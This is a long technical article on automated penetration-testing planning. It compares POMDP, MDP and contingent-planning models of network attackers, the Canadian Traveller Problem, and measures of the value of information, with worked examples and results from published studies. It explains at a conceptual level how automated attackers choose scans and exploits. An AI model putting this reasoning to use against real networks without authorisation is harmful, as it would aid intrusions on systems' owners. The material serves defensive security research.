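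The researchers tested 4AL on a network layout that Core Security used for its own tests, with exploits from the company's database and 50 days since the last penetration test. Two hosts were valuable, worth 9,000 and 5,000. Each port scan or exploit subtracted 10 from the attacker's reward, and identifying an operating system subtracted 50. On networks small enough to solve as a single POMDP, the researchers compared the two methods over 2,000 simulated attacks. 4AL's attacks were worth 1.96% less on average and 14.1% less in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, 4AL always finished in under 37 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

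The approximation is impressively fast, but its losses were measured only on very small networks. The average loss grew steadily with the number of machines, from −1.14% for one machine to 4.37% for six. A negative loss would mean the approximation did better than the full POMDP, so the figure for one machine probably reflects random variation in the simulations. Nobody could calculate the loss for 100 machines, because the full POMDP was far too large to solve.

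These experiments also did not compare 4AL with the method it was meant to improve on, scanning everything and then running a classical planner. Sarraute and colleagues called the comparison an important open question and planned to study it next. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* still described the answer as uncertain seven years after the conference paper.

### Replacing hidden configurations with fixed chances

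A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simpler model in which the attacker always sees the state but cannot be sure what an action will do. Hoffmann suggests it as a middle ground between classical planning and POMDPs. The modeller replaces each exploit's configuration requirements with a fixed chance of success (0.3 in Hoffmann's example). The state then consists only of the links and which hosts the attacker controls. The model has no scans because the attacker has nothing left to discover.

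An exploit's fixed chance of success is the total probability that the initial belief gives to the configurations on which the exploit works. Hoffmann points out that Core Security could set this chance directly from its success statistics, instead of using them only to adjust costs.

Backes, Hoffmann, Speicher, Steinmetz et al. (2017) chose an MDP in *Simulated Penetration Testing and Mitigation Analysis* because they found POMDPs impractical to build and solve. The paper covers the same kind of search for the best set of fixes. In one example, an exploit takes over a web server with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the server with probability 0.01. After a crash, the attacker cannot use any other weakness on that server.

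The drawback of an MDP is that the attacker cannot learn during the attack. The chance that an exploit works stays fixed, whereas in a POMDP it changes with every observation. Suppose exploits A and B each have a fixed chance of 20%. An attacker planning with the MDP would expect to gain 10 from trying A and, in the 80% of cases where A failed, another 10 from trying B, for a total of 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. On the imaginary 100 hosts, however, at least one of the exploits works on only 24. The real value of this plan is therefore 24 − 10 − 8 = 6, which is less than the 10 from trying A and then stopping.

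Repeated attempts cause an even larger error. If an MDP gives an exploit a 0.3 chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With enough attempts, success is practically certain, and if each attempt has a cost of 10, the average total cost is 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33. On a real host, repetition usually changes nothing, because the exploit works at the first attempt on the 30% of hosts that have the right configuration and never works on the other 70%. An MDP that doesn't restrict repeated attempts would therefore make almost every host look easy to take.

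Hoffmann solves this by letting the attacker use each exploit at most once on each target. In the formal version from his 2015 talk, the state also includes the set of actions still available. Using an action with success probability p adds its effects with probability p and changes nothing with probability 1 − p. In both cases the attacker incurs the action's cost and the action leaves the set. The 0.3 chance therefore stays at 0.3, and every attack ends after a limited number of steps.

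This rule does not solve the problem with A and B, because they are different exploits and the attacker may still use each once. Hoffmann suggests recording some of what the attacker has learned. After A fails, for example, the model could rule out every exploit that depends on the same property of the host. This would give the right decision here, because B is no longer worth trying. But B still works on 4 of the 80 remaining hosts, so if the host were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the attacker should try it (0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40). Hoffmann leaves open whether anyone can design such shortcuts with a guaranteed limit on the error.

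### Who decides what the attacker believes?

Whether the attacker stops or goes on depends on the value that somebody has assigned to the host. In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (2018), Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues object that people find it very hard to assign such values to the parts of a network, and that different values can change the plan unpredictably. When they built a POMDP for comparison, they set a reward of 1,000 for reaching a target and a penalty of 1,000 for giving up while a target was still within reach. They considered these rewards the weakest part of their model. Hoffmann prefers to give the attacker a limited budget and look for the policy with the highest chance of reaching the target, so that the security team has to choose only the target and the budget.

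A budget does not help with the initial belief, which Shmaryahu and colleagues regard as the most important problem. They call the model of software updates crude and oversimplified. Sarraute and colleagues also named the initial belief as the main weakness of their test, and Hoffmann wrote in 2015 that how to obtain it was "still wide open".

In the example with two exploits, the attacker's best decision after A fails depends on the daily chance that the user switches on the protection. If that chance is 4.5%, the protection is still off on about 25% of hosts after 30 days, and the attacker should stop. If it is 2%, the protection is still off on about 55% of hosts, so B has about a 15% chance of working after A has failed, and trying it is worth about 5 instead of −5. Without good data on how users behave, a modeller could easily confuse the two rates.

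Scans can correct only some errors of this kind. In the example, no scan reveals whether the protection is on, so the attacker must rely on its initial estimate until an exploit succeeds or fails. Under Bayes' rule, a configuration that starts with a probability of zero also stays at zero, whatever the attacker observes.

The assumption that hosts are independent may be just as important. Suppose that the protection is off with probability 0.3 on each of four hosts. If four users decide separately, the chance that it is off on all four is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If one administrator decides for all four, the chance is 30%, and the attacker can infer from a single successful exploit that the other hosts are unprotected too. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann acknowledged in the workshop paper that knowing some machines in a network provides information about the others. A POMDP can represent this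 dependence in its initial belief, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

The initial belief also depends on whose knowledge it represents. The update model describes a company's own testing tool, which examined every host a few weeks ago. An outside intruder would not have that information. Hoffmann says that the initial belief should ideally capture what different kinds of real attackers know, and suggests starting from the results of common scanning programs. Shmaryahu and colleagues did something similar for a large organisation, scanning its network from outside and from within each subnetwork and using the frequency of each configuration as its probability. These probabilities are measured rather than guessed, but an outsider could not have made most of the scans. An attacker who starts with them therefore already knows which systems are common deep inside the network.

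More recent methods have not removed the need for such a model. Chattopadhayay and Halder built a program that calculates the belief separately and gives a language model only the result, not the record of past actions and observations. This improved the language model's decisions in a simulated attack, but the program needs the probabilities of state changes and observations in advance. Simon and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which does not require anyone to specify an initial belief. The networks chosen for training take its place, because a program that is often trained on a configuration will learn to act as if that configuration were common.

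Shmaryahu and colleagues proposed giving the attacker only a set of possible configurations, without probabilities. This made planning many orders of magnitude faster.

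## Can an attack be planned under uncertainty without probabilities?

Shmaryahu and colleagues based their model on contingent planning, which they presented as a middle ground between classical planning and POMDPs. Their attacker still has to scan, try exploits and react to the results, but nobody has to estimate probabilities or put a value on each host.

### Beliefs as sets and plans as trees

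In contingent planning, a belief b is the set of states that the attacker still considers possible. The attacker can use an action only if its preconditions hold in every state in b. An exploit a changes each state as it would in classical planning, so the new belief is

a(b) = {a(s) : s ∈ b}.

A sensing action for a fact p changes none of the states but splits the belief into two smaller ones:

b₁ = {s ∈ b : p is true in s} and b₀ = {s ∈ b : p is false in s}.

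The attacker continues with b₁ or b₀, depending on the observation. The planner runs before the attack, when the observation is not yet available, so its plan must cover both cases. The plan is a tree in which an exploit has one continuation and a sensing action has two. In the standard definition, the tree is a solution if the attacker has reached the goal at the end of every branch.

Suppose that in the four-host network, the attacker knows everything except whether P is vulnerable. The initial belief contains two states. A probe of P has a cost of 2 and reveals the version of its print service, which settles the question. One possible plan is:

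```
take W (10)
  |
probe P (2)
  |
  |-- vulnerable: take P (20), take D (10)    total 42
  |
  |-- safe:       take F (10), take D (30)    total 52
```

An attacker who knew about P from the start would have spent 40 or 50, so the missing information adds only the cost of the probe.

Probes are less informative in Shmaryahu and colleagues' model. They reveal a host's operating system and programs, but the existence of a vulnerability is a separate, hidden fact, because an outsider often cannot see whether a host has a particular security patch. The exploit action has a conditional effect, giving the attacker control only if the vulnerability exists. The attacker does not automatically learn the result. After an exploit against P, the attacker's belief contains one state in which P was vulnerable and the attacker controls it, and another in which P was safe and the attacker does not. The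 attacker can distinguish the two with a further sensing action that checks for control.

The rule about preconditions makes this attacker more cautious than the one in the POMDP. An exploit requires a particular operating system and program, so the attacker has to confirm both before trying it. The POMDP policy could try a Windows exploit without checking because the host probably ran Windows. This attacker can't reason that way, since a set of possibilities doesn't record how likely each one is.

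A set can still express knowledge that connects several hosts. The initial belief is a list of logical statements, such as "this host runs one of these two operating systems" or "one of these two hosts runs a web server". If the attacker finds no web server on the first host, it can conclude that the second has one.

### From blocked roads to blocked exploits

The model derives from the Canadian Traveller's Problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991) introduced in *Shortest paths without a map*. A traveller has a complete road map but does not know which roads snow has closed, and discovers that a road is closed only on reaching one end of it. The aim is a strategy that keeps the total distance within a given ratio of the shortest open route, whichever roads are closed.

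This original version has no probabilities, but Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved it PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *Complexity of Canadian traveler problem variants* (Fried, Shimony and colleagues, 2013) later proved the same for the version in which each road has a known chance of being closed. Leaving out the probabilities therefore does not make the traveller's best strategy easy to find. Fried and colleagues also studied maps on which the possible routes do not overlap. An efficient method exists for these maps, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the traveller can also check roads from a distance, as an attacker can scan a host before attacking it.

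Hoffmann adapted the puzzle to network attacks in 2015 and called the result the Canadian Hacker Problem. Hosts take the place of towns, and exploits take the place of roads. An exploit that does not work is a blocked road, and each one has a known probability of being blocked. There are two differences:

- The hacker has to attempt an exploit to find out whether it is blocked, whereas the traveller can see a closed road from its near end.
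- The hacker keeps every host it has taken and can attack from any of them, so it never has to drive back.

The four-host network shows both effects if we read its costs as distances for the traveller. If the link from W to P is blocked, the traveller sees this at W and goes through F, for a total of 50. The hacker first wastes 20 on a failed exploit against P, for a total of 70. If the link from P to D is blocked instead, the traveller has to return from P to W before going through F, for a total of 90. The hacker wastes 10 on the failed exploit against D but can then attack F directly from W, for a total of 80.

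In Hoffmann's second version, each exploit works only on certain configurations, and the attacker can scan for parts of a configuration, so one scan may reveal something about several exploits. This version is a POMDP with a probability distribution over the configurations. Shmaryahu and colleagues' contingent planning model replaces this distribution with a set of possible configurations. The same four researchers published a first version of their model in Bernardini, Chien and colleagues (2016), *Proceedings of the 10th Scheduling and Planning Applications woRKshop (SPARK)*.

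### When may the attacker give up?

The standard definition of a solution requires a plan to reach the goal in every possible case. Some of the possible networks have no open route to the target, so a planner would find no solution, even if the attack would succeed in every other case. A weaker definition requires success in at least one case, but the planner could then assume that every exploit works, which leads back to classical planning.

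The POMDP model solves this with an action for giving up, but somebody has to set that action's cost. If the cost is the same as for any other action, the best plan is to give up immediately. If the cost is very high, a contingent planner has to search through every plan that never gives up before it can use the action.

Shmaryahu and colleagues instead let the attacker give up only when its belief is hopeless, meaning that none of the states in it has an open route to a target. This rule depends on Hoffmann's assumption that exploits change neither the links nor the configurations. Whether a network has an open route therefore depends only on how it was at the start, and the attacker cannot close a route by making a bad choice. If it could, a planner could satisfy the rule by steering the attack into a dead end.

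They prove that a plan that follows this rule succeeds in every network where success is possible. If the real network has an open route, that network stays in the attacker's belief throughout the attack, since no correct observation can rule it out. The belief therefore never becomes hopeless, and the attacker cannot stop before reaching a target. They also prove the converse. Any plan that succeeds in every network with an open route follows the rule once it has a final check of each target, which distinguishes success from a hopeless network.

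To recognise a hopeless belief, the planner checks whether every route to any target requires an exploit already known to be blocked. In the four-host network, an attacker who controls W and has run out of exploits against both F and P can stop without having seen D.

The argument fails when the attacker's budget is limited, as the workshop paper in Bernardini and colleagues points out. Suppose the attacker can spend 50. The route through F costs all of it, but an attacker who tries P first and fails has only 20 left and needs 40. Even a probe of P would leave only 38. The attacker's own choices create these dead ends, and an exploit that crashes its target can create them too. The rule therefore does not fit the limited budget that Hoffmann recommends for a realistic attacker.

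The rule also produces a very persistent attacker. In the earlier example with exploits A and B, the attacker in the POMDP stopped after A failed, because B had only about a 5% chance of working. Here the attacker has to try B because it could still work. Shmaryahu and colleagues describe the result as a maximally successful attack. This suits a defender who wants to know everything an intruder could reach, but a real intruder would often move on to an easier target.

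### How the solver builds a plan

The solver extends CPOR, a general contingent planner from Komarnitsky and Shani's (2016) *Computing Contingent Plans Using Online Replanning*. CPOR plans up to the next sensing action, creates a branch for each possible observation, and plans again from the end of each branch. Their guarantee that it finds a solution covers only problems without dead ends, because a planner that looks no further than the next observation may make a mistake it cannot undo. In the hacking model, every dead end exists from the start, so the give-up rule can handle them.

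Shmaryahu and colleagues replaced CPOR's general method of choosing actions with one designed for networks:

1. Assume that every exploit works unless it is known to be blocked, and use Dijkstra's algorithm to find a shortest route from a controlled host to a target.
2. Select the first host on this route that the attacker does not yet control.
3. List the vulnerabilities the host might have. Probe for the operating system or program that the largest number of them require.
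4. If the known properties match a possible vulnerability, try the exploit and check for control. If not, probe for another property.
5. When the attacker gains control of the host, return to step 1.
6. If every possible exploit against the host has failed, check whether any route to a target remains. Continue if one does, and otherwise declare the belief hopeless.

The first step is the same optimistic calculation a classical planner would make. The solver in effect reruns a simple classical planner after every unexpected result, but it works through all of these results before the attack begins. It also ignores costs, so in the four-host network it has no basis for choosing between the routes through F and P, which have the same number of steps.

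Two techniques keep the work manageable. The solver stores the initial description and the history of actions and observations instead of listing the states in a belief, and it works backwards through the history to the initial description to check whether a fact holds. It also looks for branches that can share the same continuation, which turns the tree into a smaller graph. The reduction can be large, because a tree may double in size with every uncertain fact. On one version of the Canadian Traveller's Problem, Komarnitsky and Shani report that an older planner produced a plan with 131,069 nodes, while CPOR produced one with 47.

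### Tests against a POMDP

To compare the two approaches, Shmaryahu and colleagues took samples of two or three hosts from a real organisation's network and solved each one both ways. They used SARSOP for the POMDP, as Sarraute and colleagues had done. The table also includes a version of the contingent planner that chose actions at random.

| Hosts | Programs | Vulnerabilities | States | POMDP: seconds | Contingent: seconds | POMDP: reward | Contingent: reward | Random choices: reward |
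|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 203 | 0.75 | 0.009 | 291 | 256 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 493 | 5.1 | 0.009 | 266 | 247 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 393 | 316 | −4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4,913 | 587 | 0.18 | 270 | 245 | −14 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8,323 | 3,349 | 0.19 | 139 | 115 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 20,213 | no result | 0.30 | no result | 104 | 7 |

The contingent plans earned 7% to 20% less than the POMDP policies. With 8,323 states, the contingent planner was more than 17,000 times faster than the POMDP solver. According to the text of the 2018 paper, the POMDP solver first failed at this size, but the paper's table lists a running time for it there and lacks a result only at 20,213 states.

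The contingent plans must have earned less reward than the POMDP policies because of the number, cost and timing of their steps. Under the give-up rule they take a target whenever that is possible, so the POMDP policies cannot have succeeded more often. The comparison used discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, so unnecessary probes reduce a plan's reward even if their action costs are low. Hoffmann had argued in 2015 that discounting makes little sense for attacks, because each one takes place within a fairly short time.

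More surprisingly, random choices give results close to zero on five of the six networks, so the good results of the main version depend on its rules for choosing hosts and probes. A plan that satisfies the definition of a solution can still be a very poor attack.

The size of the gap also depends on the rewards that Shmaryahu and colleagues invented for the POMDP. They deducted only 0.1 for probing for an operating system and 1 for probing for a program, far less than the reward for reaching a target. The penalty for giving up too early also pushed the POMDP attacker to persist, as the give-up rule requires. An attacker with less to gain might have stopped sooner, and the contingent plans would then have compared less well.

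### Tests on real networks

The planner also produced plans for the networks of two organisations on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory. The first network had 35 hosts, 50 programs and 60 types of vulnerability, and planning took 116 seconds. The second had 95 hosts, 10 programs and 30 types of vulnerability, and planning took 3,270 seconds, or about 55 minutes. The paper also gives 3,270 as the number of nodes in the second plan, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

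Both networks are far too large to handle as a single POMDP. In the 2017 version, Shmaryahu and colleagues estimated that the first network has 2^(35 × 2 × 25 × 5) = 2^8750 states, based on 35 hosts, two operating systems, 25 programs per system and five vulnerabilities per program. This is a rough overestimate, because a host does not run both operating systems at once. The figure for the second network is 2^4275. If the superscript formatting is lost, these figures become 28750 and 24275, which makes the real networks look scarcely larger than the last sample in the table.

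However, the planner did not have to deal with all of this uncertainty. The 2017 version explains that on the real network it followed only the branches that agreed with the true configuration. If a host ran Windows 7 and the plan included a probe for Windows NT, the planner planned only for a negative answer. The plan therefore branched only on whether exploits worked. The 2018 paper does not mention this shortcut, but it reports the same 116 seconds for the first network and almost the same number of nodes (1,435 instead of 1,453), so the shortcut probably applies there too. An attacker cannot rule out the false configurations beforehand, so a complete plan would need branches for them as well. Nobody has shown how long the planner would take to produce such a plan for a network of this size.

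### How realistic is the attacker's uncertainty?

A scan by the network's owner reports one operating system for each host, so Shmaryahu and colleagues had to add the uncertainty themselves. In the 2017 version, they gave each host one extra operating system and three extra programs it might be running. In 2018, they let each host have any operating system found in its part of the network and added a few programs from neighbouring hosts. The possible vulnerabilities were exactly those the scanner had reported, but the attacker did not know which were real.

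This helps the attacker a lot, because the true configuration is always on the list and the list is short. The researchers also removed every host without a serious vulnerability, so the attacker spent no effort examining them. The attacker knew the whole topology as well. The 2017 version suggests adding sensing actions that reveal a controlled host's neighbours, but warns that an attacker with no map at all would have to move through the network blindly.

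A set of possible configurations is still easier to obtain than a probability distribution. An administrator may know which operating systems are in use in one part of the network without knowing how common each one is. Including unnecessary configurations does not make the plan wrong, although it will take longer to compute and may include useless probes. Omitting a possible configuration is more serious, because the plan will have no branch for it. Giving a configuration a probability of zero in a POMDP has much the same effect.

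The workshop paper explains why keeping the POMDP and giving every configuration the same probability can work badly. Suppose there are many old operating systems that are easy to attack but very rare. An attacker who assumes they are as common as any other system will waste a long series of exploits on them. The contingent planner has the same problem, because its third step probes for whatever property the most vulnerabilities require. It would probe for an old system with 20 known vulnerabilities before a modern one with two, even if only one host in 100 still ran the old system.

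### Choosing between plans without probabilities

The plan that probes P is one of three sensible plans for the four-host network. The attacker could also try P without probing it and fall back on F if the exploit fails, or take F straight away.

| Plan | Total cost if P is vulnerable | Total cost if P is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe P, then choose | 42 | 52 |
| Try P, fall back on F | 40 | 70 |
| Take F without checking P | 50 | 50 |

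All three plans reach D in both cases, so all are valid solutions. If the probability p that P is vulnerable were known, the plans could be compared by average cost, which is 52 − 10p for the first, 70 − 30p for the second and 50 for the third. Probing is therefore best if p is between 20% and 90%, so a rough estimate of p would often be enough.

Without p, the comparison needs another standard. *Comparative Criteria for Partially Observable Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Hoffmann and Shani, 2019) suggests several. Under the strictest, dominance, one plan is better than another only if it costs no more in any possible state and less in at least one. None of the three plans dominates another. Trying P first has the lowest best-case cost, at 40, and F has the lowest worst-case cost, at 50, so neither comparison selects the probe.

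The workshop paper describes the best case as too optimistic and the worst case as too pessimistic, and proposes counting failures as a compromise. For example, a planner might assume that at most two exploits will fail, and compare only the branches that fit this assumption. In tests on generated networks of 4 to 16 hosts, this distinguished a good version of the planner from a poor one. But deciding how many failures are plausible is a rough judgement about probability. Shmaryahu and colleagues accept this, and assume that the planner's user has at least a crude idea of which outcomes are likely.

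The standard that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis set for their traveller requires no such judgement. It compares each plan's cost with what a fully informed attacker would spend, which is 40 if P is vulnerable and 50 if it is safe. At worst, taking F without checking costs 25% more than that, trying P first costs 40% more, and the plan with the probe costs 5% more. The plan with the probe is therefore best by this standard.

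## How large can the advantage of full knowledge be?

If the attacker has probabilities for the possible configurations, the comparison with a fully informed attacker can use averages instead of the worst case. The difference is then the expected value of perfect information, a term from decision theory for how much better the attacker would do on average if it learned the true configuration before the attack.

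### The expected value of perfect information

Let b₀(c) be the probability of configuration c, and let V(π, c) be the result of policy π when c is the true configuration. The result can be a reward, a chance of success or a cost with a minus sign. The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = Σ꜀ b₀(c) max_π V(π, c) − max_π Σ꜀ b₀(c) V(π, c).

In the first sum, the attacker learns c and then chooses the best policy for it. In the second, the attacker must choose one policy for all configurations, although this policy can include scans and react to their results.

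In the four-host network, where P is vulnerable with probability p, a fully informed attacker spends 50 − 10p on average. Probing P first adds 2 to this average, trying P without a probe adds 20(1 − p), and going straight to F adds 10p. The uninformed attacker chooses whichever adds least, so the value of perfect information is the smallest of these three numbers. It never exceeds 2, because a probe reveals the same fact and adds only 2. If the attacker could not probe, the value could be as high as 6.7, when p is two thirds.

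For an optimal planner, this value is never negative. Let π* be the best policy for an uninformed attacker. An informed attacker could ignore what it knows and follow π*, so its best result in each configuration c is at least as good as V(π*, c). Its average best result is therefore at least as good as the average for π*. The two averages are equal only if π* is the best policy in every configuration. The same argument applies to partial information, such as a network map without the configurations. The argument assumes that the information is true, that obtaining it uses no resources, and that the attacker finds the best policy both with and without it.

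### One vulnerable machine among eight

Suppose that exactly one of eight machines is vulnerable, and each is equally likely to be the one. Trying an exploit on a machine takes one step. A scan also takes one step and rules out half of the remaining candidates. The attacker succeeds if it compromises the vulnerable machine within a limited number of steps.

| Steps available | Attacker knows the machine | Best possible search | Attacker never scans |
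|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three steps, the best search is to scan twice and try one of the two machines left. With four, the attacker can scan three times and then try the only remaining candidate. Full knowledge raises the best searcher's chance of success by 87.5 percentage points with one step, 50 points with three and nothing with four. An attacker that never scans would still gain 50 points with four. Scanning makes no difference with one or two steps, so a test with such a small budget could not distinguish the two attackers.

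The number of steps a scan takes matters just as much. If a scan took two steps, even the best searcher would have only a 50% chance with a budget of four steps, and full knowledge would add 50 percentage points instead of none. If scans took no steps, the attacker could always find the machine first, and full knowledge would add nothing at any budget. The assumption that one scan covers half the candidates is also generous. If each scan covered only one machine and took as long as an exploit, the attacker might as well try the exploit, and the last column of the table would apply to everyone.

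Another way to score the attackers is by the average number of steps they need when there is no limit. An attacker that knows the machine needs one step. The best searcher scans twice and tries the two remaining machines in turn, which takes 3.5 steps on average. An attacker that never scans needs 4.5. Full knowledge therefore saves the best searcher an average of 2.5 steps, even though it doesn't improve that searcher's chance of success at a budget of four. Hoffmann's preferred measure, the chance of success within a budget, can miss an advantage that shows up in the average number of steps.

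On larger networks, poor searching can add far more steps than a lack of information does. With 1,024 machines, an attacker can succeed in 11 steps, using ten scans and one exploit, while an attacker that never scans needs an average of 512.5.

Pieces of partial information can also help more together than separately. Suppose the attacker has two steps and gets a hint that rules out half the machines, as a scan would. Its best chance rises from 25% to 50%. A second such hint raises it to 100%, and a third adds nothing. The gain from a piece of information therefore depends on what the attacker already has. A test that adds information in levels, such as the map first and then the vulnerabilities, could show different gains for each if it reversed the order.

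### Separating ignorance from poor searching

Part of a real agent's information advantage is the expected value of perfect information, which even an ideal searcher would gain. It can be called the unavoidable cost of ignorance. The rest depends on the agent. Let F and U be the agent's scores with and without the information, and let F* and U* be the best possible scores in the same two situations. Then

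F − U = (F* − U*) + [(U* − U) − (F* − F)].

The term F* − U* is the unavoidable loss from ignorance. The term in square brackets is the agent's extra loss from searching badly. It measures how far the agent falls short of the best uninformed attacker, minus any shortfall that remains when the agent has the information. The subtraction is needed because some weaknesses, such as being unable to run a particular exploit, have nothing to do with searching and will make the agent fail whether or not it has the information.

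The attacker that never scans uses full knowledge perfectly, so its F* − F is zero. With a budget of three steps, full knowledge gives it an advantage of 62.5 points, of which 50 come from unavoidable ignorance and 12.5 from poor searching. With four steps, the advantage is 50 points, all from poor searching. Learning to scan would remove a fifth of the advantage at three steps and all of it at four.

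Nobody can calculate U* on a real network, because that would require solving a POMDP for the whole network. But U* is at least as high as the result of any attacker that lacks full knowledge, so a good result by such an attacker limits how large the advantage of full knowledge can be. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four automated attack tools in a cyber range with 56 machines and eight network segments. Each tool had six hours and started with access to one workstation and no knowledge of the other systems, apart from a standard list of passwords. The best tool, Lore, took control of 97% of the machines on average. Caldera took 7%, and Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit took none.

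Even a fully informed attacker could not take more than 100% of the machines, so the unavoidable loss from ignorance under these conditions was at most about three percentage points. A map would not necessarily have raised Caldera's score by 93 points. Lore could use roughly 6,000 attack techniques, while Caldera ran with 162, so Caldera might have lacked a working exploit for many machines even with full knowledge of them. Lore is also the researchers' own tool, and none of the machines had antivirus software or other active defences. The loss from ignorance could be much larger in a network whose defences reacted to noisy scans.

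Differences in searching are clearer when every attacker has the same actions. Simon and colleagues trained several versions of a reinforcement learning program on simulated networks of five to eight hosts, with a new network for each attack. The program saw only the result of its latest action, so after scanning a second host it could no longer see the result for the first. A version that kept a record of everything it had found learned four times faster than most of the others, and twice as fast as one with a more complex form of memory. The version with no memory needed far more steps to finish an attack. All the versions could have gathered the same information, so the extra steps came from failing to keep and use it.

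The planners that Shmaryahu and colleagues compared also began with equal information, yet random choices earned far less than the POMDP policy. If a test gave the random attacker both the complete configuration and a sensible plan for using it, the measured advantage would be very large, but most of it would come from the attacker's better choices.

### How true information can lower a score

An imperfect agent can do worse with more information. Suppose an agent limited to four steps normally scans three times and then takes the vulnerable machine, so it always succeeds. A tester then gives it an accurate network map. The agent notices that four machines have more connections than the rest, assumes they are the important ones, and uses all four steps to try exploits on them. If the vulnerability is unrelated to the number of connections, the agent succeeds only 50% of the time.

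The map's measured advantage is −50 points. An ideal attacker would succeed with or without the map, so F* − U* is zero. The agent's shortfall is zero without the map and 50 points with it, so the term in square brackets is −50. This doesn't contradict the proof that information never harms an optimal planner, because this agent was not optimal and could have done better by ignoring the map.

Since F* − U* cannot be negative, a negative advantage means either that the agent made worse use of its opportunities with the information than without it, or that the result is due to chance, which is a serious possibility if the tester ran the agent only a few times. A small positive advantage is harder to interpret, because the information may have been worth little, or it may have been valuable but the agent used it badly.

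### Worst-case bounds

These averages all depend on the initial probabilities. Research on the Canadian Traveller Problem gives limits that hold without them, usually by assuming that at most k roads are blocked. *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris, 2022) describes Westphal's result for the basic case. No strategy without random choices can guarantee a distance below 2k + 1 times the shortest open route, and a simple strategy achieves this ratio.

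A map with k + 1 separate routes of equal length, each with a possible blockage at the far end, shows why the ratio cannot be lower. In the worst case, the first k routes the traveller tries are all blocked, so the traveller walks each of them in both directions and then walks the open one, for a total of 2k + 1 lengths. The simple strategy is to return to the start after every blockage and take the shortest route that might still be open. Each route it tries is no longer than the shortest open one, so the total is at most 2k + 1 times that length on any map.

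A traveller who tries these equal routes in random order meets k/2 blocked ones on average, which lowers the expected ratio to k + 1. Bampis and colleagues report that no random strategy can guarantee a lower one. A strategy that achieves this ratio is known only for maps whose routes share no intermediate points.

Half of the distance on each failed route is the journey back, which a hacker does not have to make. An attacker that cannot scan can therefore succeed with at most k + 1 times the effort of a fully informed attacker, where k is the number of exploits that do not work. It follows the route that takes the least effort from any host it controls, and looks for a new one after each failure. It keeps every host it has taken, including its starting point, so the best route that might still work never takes more effort than the route a fully informed attacker would have chosen at the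 start. Each of the k failures wastes at most that much effort, and the final successful route takes at most that much again.

No strategy without random choices can improve on this. Suppose there are k + 1 exploits against one host, all with the same cost, and only the last one the attacker tries works. The attacker's total cost is then k + 1 times the minimum. Choosing the order at random reduces this ratio to k/2 + 1 on average. With seven blocked exploits, the formulas give 8 and 4.5, the same as the maximum and average number of steps that an attacker that never scans needs with eight machines.

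If a traveller replans from its current position, as the attacker does, the ratio can grow exponentially with k on some maps, because every detour can leave the traveller further from the remaining routes. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) gives a milder example on a square street grid. The target is three blocks away and the direct road is blocked. The traveller walks to the next parallel street, finds it blocked too, and keeps going in the same direction. It walks 2k + 1 blocks in total, although a five-block route was open on the other side. A hacker in this position would still control the starting point, and would switch to the other side as soon as the routes ahead required more effort than the routes there.

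Chernyshev and colleagues also found a better strategy for street grids without holes, where all blocks have the same length. Its ratio grows only in proportion to √k, and they proved that no strategy without random choices can achieve slower growth. The strategy is unlikely to help an attacker much, because few computer networks look like street grids. A subnetwork in which every host can reach every other offers many separate routes, much like the layout that produces the worst case.

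Even k + 1 is a weak guarantee in practice, because an attacker that knew nothing about a host and could not scan it might have to try nearly all of Core Impact's remote exploits to find one that worked. These limits apply to an attacker that learns only by failing, so they mainly show how much scanning can help.

Bampis and colleagues also studied a traveller whose forecast of which roads are blocked may be wrong. The more the traveller relies on the forecast, the worse the result can be if it is wrong. If the traveller must walk less than 1 + ε times the shortest distance when the forecast is correct, the worst case when it is wrong is at least 2k − 1 + 4k/ε times the shortest distance, where k is the number of blocked roads. They give a strategy that achieves this bound. With two blocked roads and ε = 1, the traveller walks less than twice the shortest distance if the forecast is right,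 but may walk 11 times that distance if it is wrong. Without a forecast, the limit is 5 times the shortest distance.

An intruder with an old network map faces the same choice. Removing the return journeys from Bampis and colleagues' example gives a worst case of at least k + k/ε, or 4 with the same numbers, compared with 3 for an attacker with no map. Relying on the map is still a risk, though a smaller one than on the roads.

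### The comparison left open in 2012

In 2012, Sarraute and colleagues left open how 4AL compares with scanning everything and then using classical planning. Both methods start with the same information, so comparing them would show how well each searches but not how much full knowledge helps.

In theory, an optimal POMDP policy cannot do worse than scanning everything first and then following a plan, since that is one of the policies the POMDP allows. This holds only if the model's probabilities and costs are correct. 4AL has no such guarantee because it only approximates the optimal policy.

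With the eight machines, an attacker that always completes its three scans before trying an exploit cannot succeed in one, two or three steps, while the best searcher has chances of 12.5%, 25% and 50%, respectively. With four steps, both always succeed. Completing every scan first is therefore a reasonable method unless the attack may have to stop early.

The costs in Sarraute and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference could be large. At 50 per machine, identifying the operating systems of 100 machines would have cost as much as the less valuable target was worth, even without port scans. But a company could spread the cost by using one set of scans to plan many attacks.

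No later study, including those by Shmaryahu and colleagues and Simon and colleagues, appears to have run this comparison. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) compared only learning methods, but its simulator would be well suited to the task. It generates networks that always have a solution, penalizes every scan and exploit, and hides the topology and configurations from the attacker while keeping a complete record of both. The study used it on networks of up to 40 hosts. An attacker that scans first would have to do so in stages, because it can scan only the hosts it has already discovered and can reach.

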